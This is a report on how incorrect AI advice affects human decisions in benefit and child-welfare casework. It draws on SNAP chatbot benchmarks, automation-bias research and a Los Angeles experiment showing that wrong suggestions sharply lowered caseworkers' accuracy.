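# How Incorrect AI Advice Affects Human Decisions in Public Administration

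## Who uses AI advice in benefit and case work, and what does it mean to rely on it well?

Public agencies and nonprofits increasingly use AI to help their staff with benefit claims and child-welfare reports. The systems answer questions about program rules, score cases for risk and draft documents. A person usually makes the decision, so the quality of the decision depends partly on how often the system is right and partly on what that person does when the system is wrong.

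Much of the recent American activity concerns SNAP, the food-assistance program formerly called food stamps, which serves roughly 36 million people. Blake's *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* reports that Michigan, Nevada and West Virginia have spent money on software that looks for likely errors in SNAP cases. States have a financial motive to reduce errors, because a new federal law will eventually require most states with payment error rates of 6% or more to cover 5 to 15% of benefit costs. The national rate in fiscal year 2025 was 10.62%. Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026) reported in June that states also hope to lighten caseloads, while advocates see little evidence of safeguards. In its memo *Use of Advanced Automation in SNAP* (2025), the US Department of Agriculture, which oversees SNAP, required state agencies to get federal approval before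 using AI in the program.

### From a client's question to a decision

A hypothetical client, aged 67, lives alone on Social Security and pays $60 a month for buses and taxis to a clinic. She asks a caseworker at a neighborhood nonprofit whether those fares matter for SNAP. The caseworker advises her, helps her fill in the application and tells her which receipts to keep, but has no power to grant or refuse benefits. The application goes to the public agency, where an eligibility worker interviews the client, checks her documents, works out her income and deductions, and decides whether she qualifies and for how much. The client can appeal if she thinks the decision is wrong.

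According to USDA guidance, federal law requires states to use merit-system employees (roughly, civil servants) for the interview and for decisions on eligibility and benefit levels. Other staff may give out program information and help people apply. In *Merit Personnel and Waivers* (2026), a memo of May 14, USDA said it was reviewing the merit-system requirement and invited states to propose demonstration projects with other staff.

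The two jobs call for different knowledge. *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026), which reports a randomized experiment with nonprofit caseworkers in Los Angeles, points out that these caseworkers may have to cover a dozen or more programs, while eligibility workers have more training on SNAP and fewer programs to master. Their mistakes also have different consequences. A client can contest an eligibility worker's decision to wrongly refuse a deduction, but if a nonprofit caseworker wrongly tells her not to claim her fares, the eligibility worker may never hear of them.

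In unemployment insurance, the decision-maker is called an adjudicator. *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) describes the process in Colorado. A claimant files and explains how the job ended, and the agency asks the former employer for its account. The adjudicator then decides whether the claimant earned enough in the relevant period and lost the job through no fault of their own. If the two accounts conflict, the adjudicator sends follow-up questions to one or both sides, which can take weeks. Either side can appeal to an administrative law judge, and quality-assurance teams audit a random sample of decisions every quarter.

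A child-welfare hotline screener decides whether a report of possible abuse or neglect should lead to an investigation, not whether anyone harmed a child. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, state law lets the county investigate or dismiss what the law calls general protective service referrals, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024). A wrong decision is still serious, because it can send investigators to a family that did not need them or leave a child in danger.

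### Chatbot answers, risk scores and drafts

The advice that reaches these workers comes in three main forms, and how they can check it depends on the form.

A chatbot's answer about a rule is, in principle, the easiest AI advice to check, because the rule exists in writing. *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers*, by Chen, Esposito and colleagues, describes a tool from Nava, a company that builds software for government programs. The tool retrieves passages from a set of vetted sources, writes a plain-language answer from them and links to the originals. A caseworker can check the answer against the original but still has to judge whether the passage fits the client, since an accurate quotation of the rule for people over 60 is bad advice for a client of 45.

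A screener cannot check a risk score against a source passage. Since 2016 Allegheny County's screeners have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which estimates from administrative records the probability that a judge will order a child's removal from home within two years of the report. The outcome is unknown on the day of the call. Even two years later, one child's outcome is little evidence of whether the estimate was accurate, since a child with a 10% risk will sometimes be removed. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' public page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes the score as the likelihood of harm. Court-ordered removal is not the same as harm, and a screener who treats them as the same may misread an accurate estimate. The screener can still ask whether the records behind the score are correct and whether the caller has reported something the records lack.

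Some scores are easier to check. Nevada's software scores possible errors in SNAP cases so that workers can look at the most suspicious ones first. A worker can open the case the same day and find out whether the error is real.

Drafts and summaries fall somewhere in between. In the Colorado project, one component reads the claim and suggests topics for follow-up, such as "accusation of falling asleep on night shift". The adjudicator picks among the topics and can add instructions. Another component then drafts questions, which the adjudicator edits, deletes or supplements. Nava has likewise built a prototype that summarizes notes of calls with clients. Staff can check every line of a draft against the case file, but omissions are harder to find. The adjudicator has to read the whole file to notice a topic the software left out, and that reading is much of the work the draft is meant to save.

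### Four outcomes for one suggestion

The federal regulation, as published in the eCFR (the government's online edition of its regulations), lets a household deduct the part of its medical expenses above $35 a month if the member who incurs them is elderly (60 or over) or disabled. The reasonable cost of transportation to treatment counts as a medical expense. If the state applies this formula unchanged, nobody reimburses the client with the clinic fares, and she has no other medical costs, then $25 of her $60 is deductible.

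Suppose the nonprofit caseworker sees a chatbot's suggestion. The suggestion may be right or wrong, and the caseworker may follow it or not.

| | The caseworker follows it | The caseworker rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| **Right suggestion:** "Yes, the part above $35 counts." | The client learns that she can deduct $25. | Underreliance: the client hears that her fares do not count. |
| **Wrong suggestion:** "No, only the treatment itself counts." | Overreliance: the client hears that her fares do not count. | Corrective override: the caseworker checks the rule and tells her that she can deduct $25. |

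Overreliance means following wrong advice, and underreliance means rejecting right advice. In this case, both cause the same harm. *U.S. Hunger Solutions*, a guide from the anti-hunger organization FRAC, explains that the deduction lowers the income on which the agency calculates the benefit and often raises the benefit. Many people already miss the deduction. According to the National Council on Aging (NCOA), fewer than one in five older SNAP recipients take it.

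If the client were a 45-year-old woman with no disability, the rows would swap, and the same suggestion, "Yes, the part above $35 counts", would be wrong. Gosciak and colleagues used a question of this kind, in which the client's age and disability status determine whether the fares are deductible.

The table doesn't show that a person can reject a wrong suggestion and still get the answer wrong. For example, the caseworker might distrust the "no" and tell the client that all $60 counts, which is also wrong. An override is fully corrective only if the person has a better answer to replace the suggestion with.

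It also ignores what the caseworker thought beforehand. Someone who already believed that fares never count, and then sees a chatbot agree, lands in the overreliance cell although the chatbot changed nothing. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, therefore distinguish the plain four-outcome view from one that takes in the person's own first answer. On that second view only the disagreements matter. Its two measures, with the formulas that *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives for them, come down to this:

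- Relative AI reliance: of the cases where the person was wrong at first and the advice was right, the share in which the person switched to the advice.
- Relative self-reliance: of the cases where the person was right at first and the advice was wrong, the share in which the person held firm.

If a caseworker starts out wrong on ten questions where the chatbot is right, and switches to its answer on six, her relative AI reliance is 60%. If she starts out right on five where the chatbot is wrong, and keeps her answer on two, her relative self-reliance is 40%. To calculate either figure, researchers must collect an initial answer before showing the advice. If the advice is on the screen from the start, they can compare people who saw it with people who worked without it, which gives the average effect of wrong advice but doesn't identify who changed their mind. Raees and Papangelis also found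 that 20 of their 22 studies used lay people or online crowd workers, so the measures are better established than any findings about professionals.

### Automation bias

In the 1990s, psychologists Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, who tested pilots in simulated flights, named one reason people follow wrong advice. They used "automation bias" for errors that arise when people rely on automated cues instead of searching vigilantly for information. They distinguished errors of commission, in which a person follows a wrong directive without checking it or despite contrary evidence, from errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the automated aid did not flag it.

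*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, measured how often people missed events that an automated aid failed to announce and how often they followed its wrong advice. Eighty students flew a simple simulator in which they tracked a moving target, watched gauges and responded to 100 events. Half had an aid that announced events and recommended actions. The experimenters told them that the aid could fail but that the gauges were always accurate. The aid stayed silent on six events, and students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of them, against 0.18 for students without it. On six other events, the aid gave a directive that the instruments contradicted, and students followed it an average of 3.92 times. The aid still helped overall, as students with it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events and students without it to about 84.

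The participants were undergraduates in a laboratory, so the size of the effect may not carry over to professionals in an office. The advice was also easier to check than it would be in casework, because the contrary evidence was on the same screen, whereas a caseworker has to find the regulation.

Errors of omission are easy to overlook in benefit work because people tend to picture a chatbot giving a bad answer. Michigan's software reviews SNAP cases for possible errors before approval. If a worker starts to treat unflagged cases as correct, errors that the software misses will pass through, even though nobody followed wrong advice. The same happens when an adjudicator never asks about a topic because it is missing from the suggested list.

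In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022) brought the concept of automation bias to the study of civil servants. They define it as undue deference, in which a person disregards contrary information or does not look for it properly. They also introduced a rival idea, selective adherence, which means following advice more readily when it matches a stereotype.

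Overreliance means accepting wrong advice, and automation bias, or deferring to the system without checking, is one possible cause. A caseworker who opens the regulation, misreads it and accepts a wrong suggestion has overrelied, but not because of automation bias. A caseworker who never checks suggestions does show automation bias, but will seem to perform very well as long as the system is right.

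### Calibration and discernment

Calibration is how closely a user's estimate of a system's accuracy matches its actual accuracy. Discernment is the ability to tell right suggestions from wrong ones in each case. A user can be well calibrated and still be unable to tell which suggestions are wrong.

Two hypothetical caseworkers, Ruth and Daniel, each see 100 suggestions from a chatbot that is right 80 times. Both estimate its accuracy at 80%, which makes them perfectly calibrated, and both follow 80 suggestions and reject 20. Ruth can't tell which suggestions are wrong and rejects 20 more or less at random, while Daniel usually spots the wrong ones.

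| | Ruth | Daniel |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate of the chatbot's accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Right suggestions followed, out of 80 | 64 | 76 |
| Wrong suggestions followed, out of 20 | 16 | 4 |
| Most correct answers possible | 68 | 92 |

Ruth follows 80% of the right suggestions and 80% of the wrong ones. She rejects the right number of suggestions overall, but she is no more likely to reject a wrong one than a right one. The difference between the two rates is a simple measure of discernment. It is zero for Ruth and 75 percentage points for Daniel, who follows 95% of the right suggestions and 20% of the wrong ones. The last row assumes that both find the correct answer whenever they reject a wrong suggestion. Even under that assumption, Ruth gets at most 68 answers correct, when she would have had 80 by accepting every suggestion.

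People can also underrate a system and still follow its wrong advice. Students in Skitka's study thought their aid's directives were right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%, but they still followed most of the wrong ones. This is one reason Raees and Papangelis separate trust, an attitude, from reliance, a behavior. A questionnaire about trust cannot measure whether people accept the right suggestions.

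The distinction applies to machines too. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) examines how well language models' confidence signals separate their correct answers from their errors. The usual measure is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence value than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On realistic factual questions, it mostly falls between 0.70 and 0.85. In a simulation at 0.71, withholding doubtful answers cut the error rate from 25% to 5% but also discarded 52% of the correct answers. A confidence label on each suggestion may therefore help a caseworker, but she will still have to judge which suggestions are correct.

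People's confidence in their own answers also affects whether they override the AI's advice. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured confidence in the system by asking people how likely a model's answer was to be correct. *Knowing About Knowing* tests how accurately people judge their own performance by comparing the number of questions they think they got right with the number they did get right.

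Suppose Ruth disagrees with the chatbot, which is right 80% of the time, on a question she handles every week and gets right 95% of the time. If her errors and the chatbot's are independent, the odds that she is right are 0.95 × 0.20 to 0.05 × 0.80, or nearly five to one, and she should keep her answer. On an unfamiliar rule where she is right only 40% of the time, the odds are six to one in the chatbot's favor. She correctly estimates the chatbot's accuracy at 80% in both cases, but if she wrongly believes her own accuracy is 40% on the familiar question too, she will replace correct answers with the chatbot's wrong ones. Gosciak and colleagues raise the possibility that something like this happens to real caseworkers, who may know the answer but not feel sure enough of it to overrule the chatbot.

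## How often are AI assistants for public services wrong?

In published tests, the best current AI assistants for public services score between about 75% and 90% for accuracy, but most general-purpose models score lower. These scores are hard to compare because some evaluators count correct multiple-choice answers, some count answers without any fault, and some count how many of the expected points an answer includes.

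### Assistants built for one service

Nava's chatbot for caseworkers is the tool closest to the Los Angeles experiment. Gosciak and colleagues gave it the multiple-choice questions from their study, and it answered 85% correctly. They designed the questions to be hard, starting from federal records of mistakes in SNAP cases. GPT-4 drafted the questions about California's version of the program, and two experts confirmed each answer.

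When researchers asked the chatbot the same 89 questions with and without answer options, it scored 85% with options and 76% in free text, a difference of about eight questions. They suggest that open-ended questions are more ambiguous and invite irrelevant details. Caseworkers type their questions without a list of options, so 76% is probably the better guide to daily use. But everyday questions may be easier than the test questions, which were drawn from topics known to be difficult.

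The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes an assistant that answers the public's questions about tax, benefits, visas and other services, using guidance from the UK government's website. Subject experts and automated tools grade its answers, and count an answer as accurate only if it meets every standard for published guidance. Accuracy rose from 76% at the earliest benchmark to 90% in the figure published in March 2026, which the team credits to its data scientists and better underlying models. Many of the inaccurate answers covered only part of the question, so the remaining 10% includes answers that were incomplete rather than false.

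GOV.UK Chat answers 88% of the questions within its scope. If 90% of these answers are accurate, about 79% of in-scope questions get an accurate answer. Giving no answer is often safer than giving a wrong one, but the user still has to find the information elsewhere.

The UK Home Office tested a tool that summarizes asylum interviews for the officials who decide the claims. Its evaluation, published in 2025, found that 9% of the summaries were inaccurate or lacked references to the interview transcript. The department removed those summaries from the pilot. An inaccurate summary can mislead an official about what the applicant said, while a missing reference only makes the summary slower to check.

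There is much less evidence on AI that looks for mistakes in SNAP cases. Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, calls the effectiveness of generative AI at this task largely unproven. The paper simulates a system, assuming that it flags 80% of the errors visible in a case file and that 80% of its flags are correct. Even a perfect system of this kind would miss income from a job the applicant never mentioned, because the file would probably contain no sign of it.

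### General-purpose models on SNAP questions

Clients and caseworkers can also use an ordinary chatbot. *Public Benefits Bench* (2026), by the AI evaluation company Vals AI, has 459 SNAP questions from all 50 states and two territories. The published scores are based on a random sample of 230. One model answers with the help of web search, a second plays the client and gives details when asked, and a third grades the conversation. Each question has about seven grading criteria, validated by SNAP experts, and the score is the share of criteria met.

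On October 12, 2026, Claude Opus 5 scored highest, with 76.9%, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 74.9% and Wonder Full with 73.8%. Of the 50 models listed, 44 scored below 70%, and the lowest got 41.4%. In the original study in June, the best of twelve models had reached 68.1%. Higher version numbers did not always bring higher scores. Claude Opus 5.5 got 70.6%, less than Claude Opus 5, and GPT-6.1 Sol got 59.3%, less than the 66.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

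An answer can miss a criterion without stating anything false. In a sample conversation, a client in Missouri asked how long leftover benefits stay on the card after eligibility ends. Federal rules let each state choose whether benefits expire after 274 days without account activity or 274 days after the state issued them, regardless of card use. The model described both methods, wrote that it could not confirm which one Missouri uses, and advised the client to plan for the second, stricter one. Missouri does use that method, so the advice was safe, but the answer met only three of the five criteria.

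The score can also make a model look better than it is. If a model has an independent 77% chance of meeting each of seven criteria, it will meet all seven only 16% of the time. Misses probably cluster in harder questions, so the true share of complete answers should be higher than 16%, but almost certainly well below 77%.

The grading model's results matched the experts' grades on 80.6% of a sample of 124 criteria. It failed 15 criteria that the experts had passed and passed seven that they had failed, so the published scores may be somewhat too low.

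Incomplete answers were already a problem in older tests. Digital Benefits Network's *AI-Powered Rules as Code* describes experiments that researchers at Georgetown University ran between June 2024 and February 2025. They asked ChatGPT (then using GPT-3.5), Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o about SNAP and Medicaid, the public health insurance program, and rated the answers from 1 to 5. The three averaged 4.1 to 4.3 for being current and specific to the state, but only 2.8 to 3.0 for completeness. The raters were not experts in state policy, and the models are now several generations old, so the scores don't show how current models perform. The researchers also noticed that wrong answers often sounded confident, which would mislead a reader who didn't know the rules.

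### Why wrong answers about benefits look right

A wrong answer about benefits can sound plausible because it is often a real rule for another state, year or client.

States differ in their options and procedures, and much of the detail is not public. The experts who worked with Vals AI found that models did poorly when the answer depended on state, county or local office practice, such as how to reschedule a missed interview. According to the model's answer in the Missouri example, the state's policy memos were behind a password. A less reliable model might have given the client another state's method. County administration by itself made little difference to scores. The median was 57.9% for states where counties or regions run the program and 59.9% for the rest.

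Answers can also be wrong because rules change. H.R. 1, the federal budget law of July 2025, removed SNAP eligibility for many immigrant groups, including refugees and asylees. A chatbot that tells a caseworker refugees qualify may be repeating the old rule, and older web pages may appear to confirm it. In the June study, answers about citizenship and immigration status met 51.7% of the criteria on average, although the test had only six such questions. Answers about exceptions to the work requirements, which the same law changed, ranked in the upper half of topics, and Vals AI suspects this is because the models had seen more discussion of them.

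The answers to some questions depend on a combination of facts about the client, as with the clinic fares. Gosciak and colleagues included 25 such questions in their full set of 770. A chatbot can answer them reliably only if it knows those facts.

Asking for the missing facts seems to help a great deal. Vals AI tested models with and without web search, and with and without a conversation in which they could ask follow-up questions. These are the average scores:

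| | No web search | Web search |
|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 28.2% | 32.7% |
| Conversation | 52.7% | 58.4% |

Conversation added about 25 percentage points, while web search added only about five. Some of the gain from conversation may have come from the simulated client's own follow-up questions, since it asked several in the Missouri example, giving the model more chances to meet a criterion. The GOV.UK Chat team adopted a similar remedy, adding clarifying questions after noticing that some users phrased their questions too ambiguously for the assistant to answer.

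### How often people get it wrong

An assistant that is wrong 24% of the time may still help if people make more mistakes without it. The fairest comparison tests both on the same questions. Unaided caseworkers in Los Angeles answered only about half of their questions correctly. For government agencies, the usual measure of error is the SNAP payment error rate, which measures incorrect payments rather than incorrect answers.

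States review about 50,000 SNAP cases a year, and USDA re-reviews about half of them. According to Chohlas-Wood, state auditors re-examine the file, interview the household again and collect new information to work out the correct benefit. These reviews produced a national payment error rate of 10.62% for fiscal year 2025, compared with 10.93% the year before (USDA, 2025). USDA (2026) reports that improper payments in fiscal year 2025 totaled $10.1 billion.

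These error rates are percentages of benefit dollars, not of cases or decisions, and they add underpayments to overpayments rather than subtracting them. In an example from FRAC (2026), a state issues $10 million in benefits. It pays $200,000 to ineligible households, overpays eligible households by $300,000, and underpays other households by $100,000. The errors total $600,000, so the state's error rate is 6%, whereas subtracting the underpayments would give 4%.

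USDA leaves small errors out of the error rate. In fiscal year 2024, it excluded any error of $56 or less. If the client with the clinic fares misses her $25 deduction, her benefit will normally change by less than $25, so the mistake would not affect the rate even if her case were in the sample.

In other ways, the rate overstates agency staff's mistakes. *How a high error rate in SNAP food aid could impact Oregon* (Lieb, 2026) reports a survey of state agencies in which recipients and administrators appeared to cause about equal shares of the errors. Since 2022, the entire benefit has also counted as an overpayment after certain procedural errors, even if the household was eligible and received the right amount, according to *SNAP Includes Extensive Payment Accuracy System* by CBPP, a left-leaning research institute.

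The rate's biggest omission is people whom an agency wrongly turned away. USDA has a separate measure for cases in which a state denied, ended or suspended benefits, and 44.5% of those cases had a fault in fiscal year 2023. The measure counts faulty procedures, unclear notices and late action as well as wrong decisions, so the share of wrong decisions may be lower.

### The money behind the error rate

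The federal government has always paid the full cost of SNAP benefits, but a law, H.R. 1, will make states with high error rates pay a share. According to Lieb, states with rates from 6% to 8% will pay 5% of benefit costs, those from 8% to 10% will pay 10%, and those above 10% will pay 15%. Missouri, with a rate of 8.7% in fiscal year 2025, could owe about $150 million a year. Nine states had rates below 6% and will owe nothing in the first year.

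Under current law, the payments begin in October 2027, although states with rates of at least 13.34% get more time. *Republicans Make Major SNAP Benefit Concession in Farm Bill Deal* (Higham, 2026) reports that on December 6, 2026, the leaders of the House and Senate agriculture committees unveiled a bipartisan farm bill that would postpone this cost sharing until fiscal year 2030. Congress has not yet passed the bill.

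The payment error rate is a poor test of whether an AI tool works, although it gives states a reason to buy one. Bauer and Schanzenbach (2026), in *The SNAP state cost-shift policy leaves the program’s existence to chance*, find that states' shares of the cost will fluctuate considerably from year to year through chance alone. A state could introduce an AI assistant, see its error rate fall by chance and wrongly credit the assistant. A tool might also make staff quicker to refuse doubtful applications, which could lower the payment error rate and save the state money even if many of the refusals were wrong.

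### From a tool's score to a caseworker's decision

An agency can't work out from the scores above how many clients will get a wrong answer, because that also depends on which suggestions the caseworker rejects, as the example of Ruth and Daniel showed. Some services add another check. At the British charity Citizens Advice, supervisors review answers from an assistant called Caddy before advisers use them.

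Real conversations may also go worse than those in a test. In the Vals AI benchmark, the model playing the client followed its instructions 99.89% of the time. But a real client may forget to mention a second job or misunderstand what counts as income, and a hurried caseworker may leave out the client's age.

An average also gives trivial and serious errors the same weight. A client told the wrong opening hours wastes a trip to the office, while one wrongly told that she is ineligible may never apply. Vals AI plans to classify its questions by what is at stake, which would make its scores more useful to an agency deciding which questions staff may ask a chatbot.

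The effect of a tool's errors also depends on which questions it gets wrong. Following a wrong answer does the client little extra harm if the caseworker would have got the question wrong anyway, but if she would have answered it correctly by herself, the tool can make her work worse. Two chatbots with the same 85% score could differ completely in this respect, and the only way to find out is to give their answers to caseworkers and see what the caseworkers decide.

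## What happens to a caseworker's answer when the chatbot is wrong?

In the Los Angeles experiment by Gosciak and colleagues, a wrong suggestion roughly halved a caseworker's chance of answering correctly. On the 35 questions that some caseworkers saw with a wrong suggestion, accuracy was 38% among those who saw no suggestion and 18.5% among those who saw a wrong one. The drop was largest on questions that most caseworkers could answer by themselves.

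### How the experiment worked

The researchers used federal records of SNAP errors from 2017 to 2022, keeping only common errors attributed to the agency, such as misapplying a policy or disregarding something the client had reported. GPT-4 drafted five multiple-choice questions for each kind of error. SNAP experts revised the wording, judged which questions were fit to use, and wrote new examples for the model where its drafts were poor. The final benchmark had 770 questions.

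In one example question that the researchers gave GPT-4, a full-time college student cares for a 3-year-old child, and the question is whether she can be part of the household for SNAP. The correct answer is yes, because students caring for a child under six are exempt from the student rule. The wrong options are that full-time students never qualify, that she qualifies only if she has a job, and that all students with dependents qualify. Someone who only half remembers the rule could believe any of these. Each question has four or five options, so a person who guesses will be right 20 to 25% of the time.

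The experiment used 89 of the 770 questions, arranged in four overlapping tests of 45 questions each. A panel next to each question showed the client's age, gender, citizenship, disability status and employment.

The 125 participants worked for more than 30 nonprofits, where they advised clients but didn't decide cases. They averaged about four years of experience, and all said they knew California's program at least slightly well. A third had taken part in the pilot of Nava's chatbot. The researchers randomly assigned 31 participants to a control group, which saw no suggestions, and 94 to a group that saw a suggestion with every question.

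The researchers also randomly assigned each of the 94 caseworkers to one of ten levels of chatbot accuracy: 53, 60, 67, 73, 80, 87, 93, 96, 98 or 100%. At 53%, 21 of the 45 suggestions were wrong. Caseworkers' total scores rose with the chatbot's accuracy up to a point, but total scores combine the effects of right and wrong suggestions. To separate these effects, the researchers compared answers to the same questions when caseworkers saw a right suggestion, a wrong one or none.

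The experiment used suggestions prepared in advance, not a live chatbot. The researchers put the questions to two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, with the instructions that Nava wrote for its own chatbot. They repeated this at four settings that control how much a model's answers vary. If a question produced more than four different suggestions, software grouped similar right answers and similar wrong answers, then picked the most typical answer from each group. Two SNAP experts and members of the research team then rated the candidates. They kept the most helpful right suggestion for each question and, if there was one, the most plausible wrong suggestion.

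The wrong suggestions were real mistakes made by language models. However, choosing the most plausible ones made the test harder than daily use, where some errors will be obvious. The models are also from 2024, and newer ones probably make fewer mistakes and fail on different questions.

The suggestion appeared gradually on the screen, as if a chatbot were typing it. The researchers spread the wrong suggestions across the test so that caseworkers couldn't predict them. A caseworker at the 98% level saw her only wrong suggestion at question 43 or 44, after at least 42 right ones.

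### The clinic fares as a test question

The experiment's question about medical transport costs is much like the case of the client with the clinic fares. The California Department of Social Services' *CalFresh Outreach Elderly/Disabled Deductions Checklist* lists reasonable transportation to treatment as a deductible expense, so the rule is easy to find outside the experiment.

A caseworker in the control group sees from the panel that the client is a senior, reads her question about the fares and chooses an option. To be sure of the answer, the caseworker has to remember that transportation counts as a medical expense and that the deduction depends on age or disability.

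A caseworker in the other group would see the same panel, question and options, along with a short explanation in favor of one answer. The explanation might be correct, for example that the fares count because the client is over 60, or wrong but just as fluent, for example that only the treatment itself counts. The caseworker couldn't check it against the state's checklist, because the researchers barred outside tools and the suggestions came without sources.

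Each test had four questions in which the client's details determined the answer. Caseworkers got 33.1% of them right without a suggestion, 67.8% with a correct suggestion and only 6.9% with an incorrect one. The last figure comes from only roughly 70 answers, about five of them correct, because each test paired just two of the four questions with incorrect suggestions and only caseworkers at the lower accuracy levels saw them. Even so, guessing would have produced 14 or more correct answers.

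### Accuracy on easy, medium and hard questions

After the experiment, the researchers sorted the 89 questions into easy, medium and hard groups of about equal size, based on how well the control group had answered them. Of the 35 questions with a wrong suggestion, four were easy, 11 were medium and 20 were hard. The table shows the share of correct answers.

| Questions | No suggestion | Wrong suggestion | Right suggestion |
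|---|---|---|---|
| All 35 | 38.0% | 18.5% | 72.9% |
| Easy (4) | 75.0% | 29.7% | 85.4% |
| Medium (11) | 53.9% | 22.2% | 79.1% |
| Hard (20) | 22.4% | 13.2% | 67.7% |

A wrong suggestion lowered accuracy by 45 percentage points on easy questions, 32 on medium ones and 9 on hard ones. The drop was smaller on harder questions partly because a wrong suggestion can't lower accuracy when the caseworker would have been wrong anyway. On the hard questions, the control group did no better than guessing, so accuracy could not fall much further.

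The pattern looks different when the loss is measured as a share of the right answers caseworkers would otherwise have given. Wrong suggestions reduced right answers by nearly the same share on easy questions (60%) and medium ones (59%), and by less on hard ones (41%). The paper describes the fall on easy questions as about two-thirds, but its own figures give 60%.

When the chatbot's suggestion was wrong, caseworkers answered correctly 18.5% of the time, less than the 20 to 25% expected from random guessing. This shows that they didn't ignore the wrong suggestions. Based on the number of people at each accuracy level, caseworkers saw 583 wrong suggestions and answered correctly about 108 times.

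The experiment can't show who changed their mind, because the researchers didn't ask for an answer before showing the suggestion. But the groups were assigned at random, so the control group's results indicate how the others would have done alone. On easy questions, about 75 of 100 caseworkers would have been right without a suggestion, but only 30 were right after seeing a wrong one. Even if all 30 were among those 75, at most 40% of the caseworkers who would have been right alone were still right after a wrong suggestion. This is an upper limit on relative self-reliance, the measure Raees and Papangelis describe. The limit is 41% for medium questions and 59% for hard ones.

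Some of those 75 caseworkers would have been right by luck, and giving up a lucky guess is different from giving up an answer they knew. If caseworkers either know the answer or guess among four options, a score of 75% means that about 67 of the 100 know it and another eight guess correctly. Since only 30 were right with a wrong suggestion, at least 37 of the 67 who knew the answer must have given it up.

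Correct suggestions had the opposite pattern, raising accuracy by 10 points on easy questions, 25 on medium ones and 45 on hard ones. Still, caseworkers got almost a third of the hard questions wrong even when shown the right answer, so they rejected many correct suggestions as well as following many wrong ones.

### Why caseworkers followed wrong suggestions

Carelessness is one possible explanation, since people who click through a test without reading properly might accept whatever the chatbot suggests. Halfway through the test, the researchers inserted an attention check that told participants to choose an option they would otherwise be unlikely to choose. Of the 125 caseworkers, 37% failed it.

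The effect was almost as large among the 79 caseworkers who passed the check, which suggests that carelessness wasn't the main cause. Their accuracy on the 35 questions fell from 39% without a suggestion to 20.6% with a wrong one. (The paper's text gives the average fall as 18 points, which matches this group. For all participants, it was 19.5.) On easy questions, their accuracy fell from 78.7% to 23.9%, a larger drop than in the full sample. The check was also strict, so failing it doesn't show that a person was careless throughout. In the control group, caseworkers who failed it scored 45% on the whole test, compared with 50% for those who passed.

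Lack of knowledge can't explain the result on easy questions either, since most of the control group got them right. Gosciak and colleagues favor the remaining explanation, that caseworkers lacked confidence in their own answers. The experiment didn't measure confidence in each answer, so this is a plausible guess.

Habit may also contribute. Caseworkers who had agreed with the chatbot 10 percentage points more often earlier in the test were about seven points more likely to accept its next suggestion. Caseworkers also didn't agree significantly less often in parts of the test with many wrong suggestions. This fits automation bias, but people who know less about SNAP have good reason to agree with the chatbot more often throughout, which would produce a similar pattern.

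Response times also suggest that caseworkers may have used the chatbot's suggestions in place of some of their own reasoning, which is harmless if the suggestions are right. They typically spent 37 seconds on a question with a suggestion and 38 seconds on one without. Since a suggestion takes time to read, caseworkers who saw one probably spent less time working out the answer themselves.

### What made little difference

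Experience didn't predict better scores. Among caseworkers who saw suggestions, each additional year of experience was associated with a score about 0.4 percentage points lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This result gives little support to the conclusion Chen and colleagues draw, in Nava's account of the same experiment and its pilot, that AI tools help newer staff in particular. The analysis covers scores on the whole test, so it doesn't show whether veterans are better at resisting wrong suggestions. The sample is also poorly suited to answering that question, because half of the participants had three years of experience or less.

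The client's age and gender didn't have a statistically significant effect on caseworkers' accuracy when they were irrelevant to the answer. In 38 of the 45 questions, the researchers changed one or the other between versions of the test. When the chatbot's suggestion was wrong, accuracy differed by about three percentage points between questions about male and female clients, and by about four between questions about older and younger ones. The experiment was too small to rule out moderate differences. Even a gap of almost 10 points between male and female clients in the control group was not statistically significant.

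Suggestions didn't clearly make the work easier either. After the test, 54% of caseworkers who had seen suggestions reported high or very high mental effort, compared with 61% of the control group, a difference that could also be due to chance.

### How reliable is the result on easy questions?

Wrong suggestions did the most harm on easy questions, which matters to agencies because it means a chatbot can damage work that staff already do well. However, this finding rests on only four questions, and the way the researchers chose them exaggerates the effect.

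The researchers called a question easy if the control group did well on it, then measured the fall in accuracy from the same group's answers. On average, only about 16 people in the control group answered each question, or about eight if it appeared in just one of the four tests. Suppose 65% of all caseworkers can answer a certain question. If eight of them try it, there is about a one-in-six chance that seven or eight will get it right, which makes the question look very easy. When other caseworkers see the same question with a wrong suggestion, their accuracy will seem to fall from 88% or 100% rather than from the true 65%.

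For hard questions, the error is in the opposite direction. Some of them look hard because the control group happened to do badly on them, so the table probably understates the harm from wrong suggestions and overstates the benefit of right ones.

In *Endogenous Stratification in Randomized Experiments*, Abadie, Chingos and West (2018) warn that using an experiment's own results to predict people's outcomes without the treatment, and then grouping people by those predictions, can cause substantial bias. Gosciak and colleagues grouped questions rather than people, but the problem is the same. They could have avoided it by using half of the control group to label the questions and the other half to measure the baseline, though 31 people are too few to do this well.

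SNAP experts had rated the difficulty of the questions before the experiment, but the new labels differed from theirs for about half. Experts may be poor judges of what nonprofit caseworkers find difficult, or the control group's scores may be too noisy to rank the questions properly. Both are probably true to some extent.

A better check comes from three questions that the researchers put in every test with the same client details. They chose these in advance, and all 31 people in the control group answered them. Across the three, accuracy was 58.1% without a suggestion, 24.7% with a wrong one and 81.7% with a right one. The fall of 33 points is a loss of 57% of the right answers, close to the 60% on easy questions. These are the results for each question:

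| Question | No suggestion | Wrong suggestion | Right suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 71.0% | 27.6% | 83.3% |
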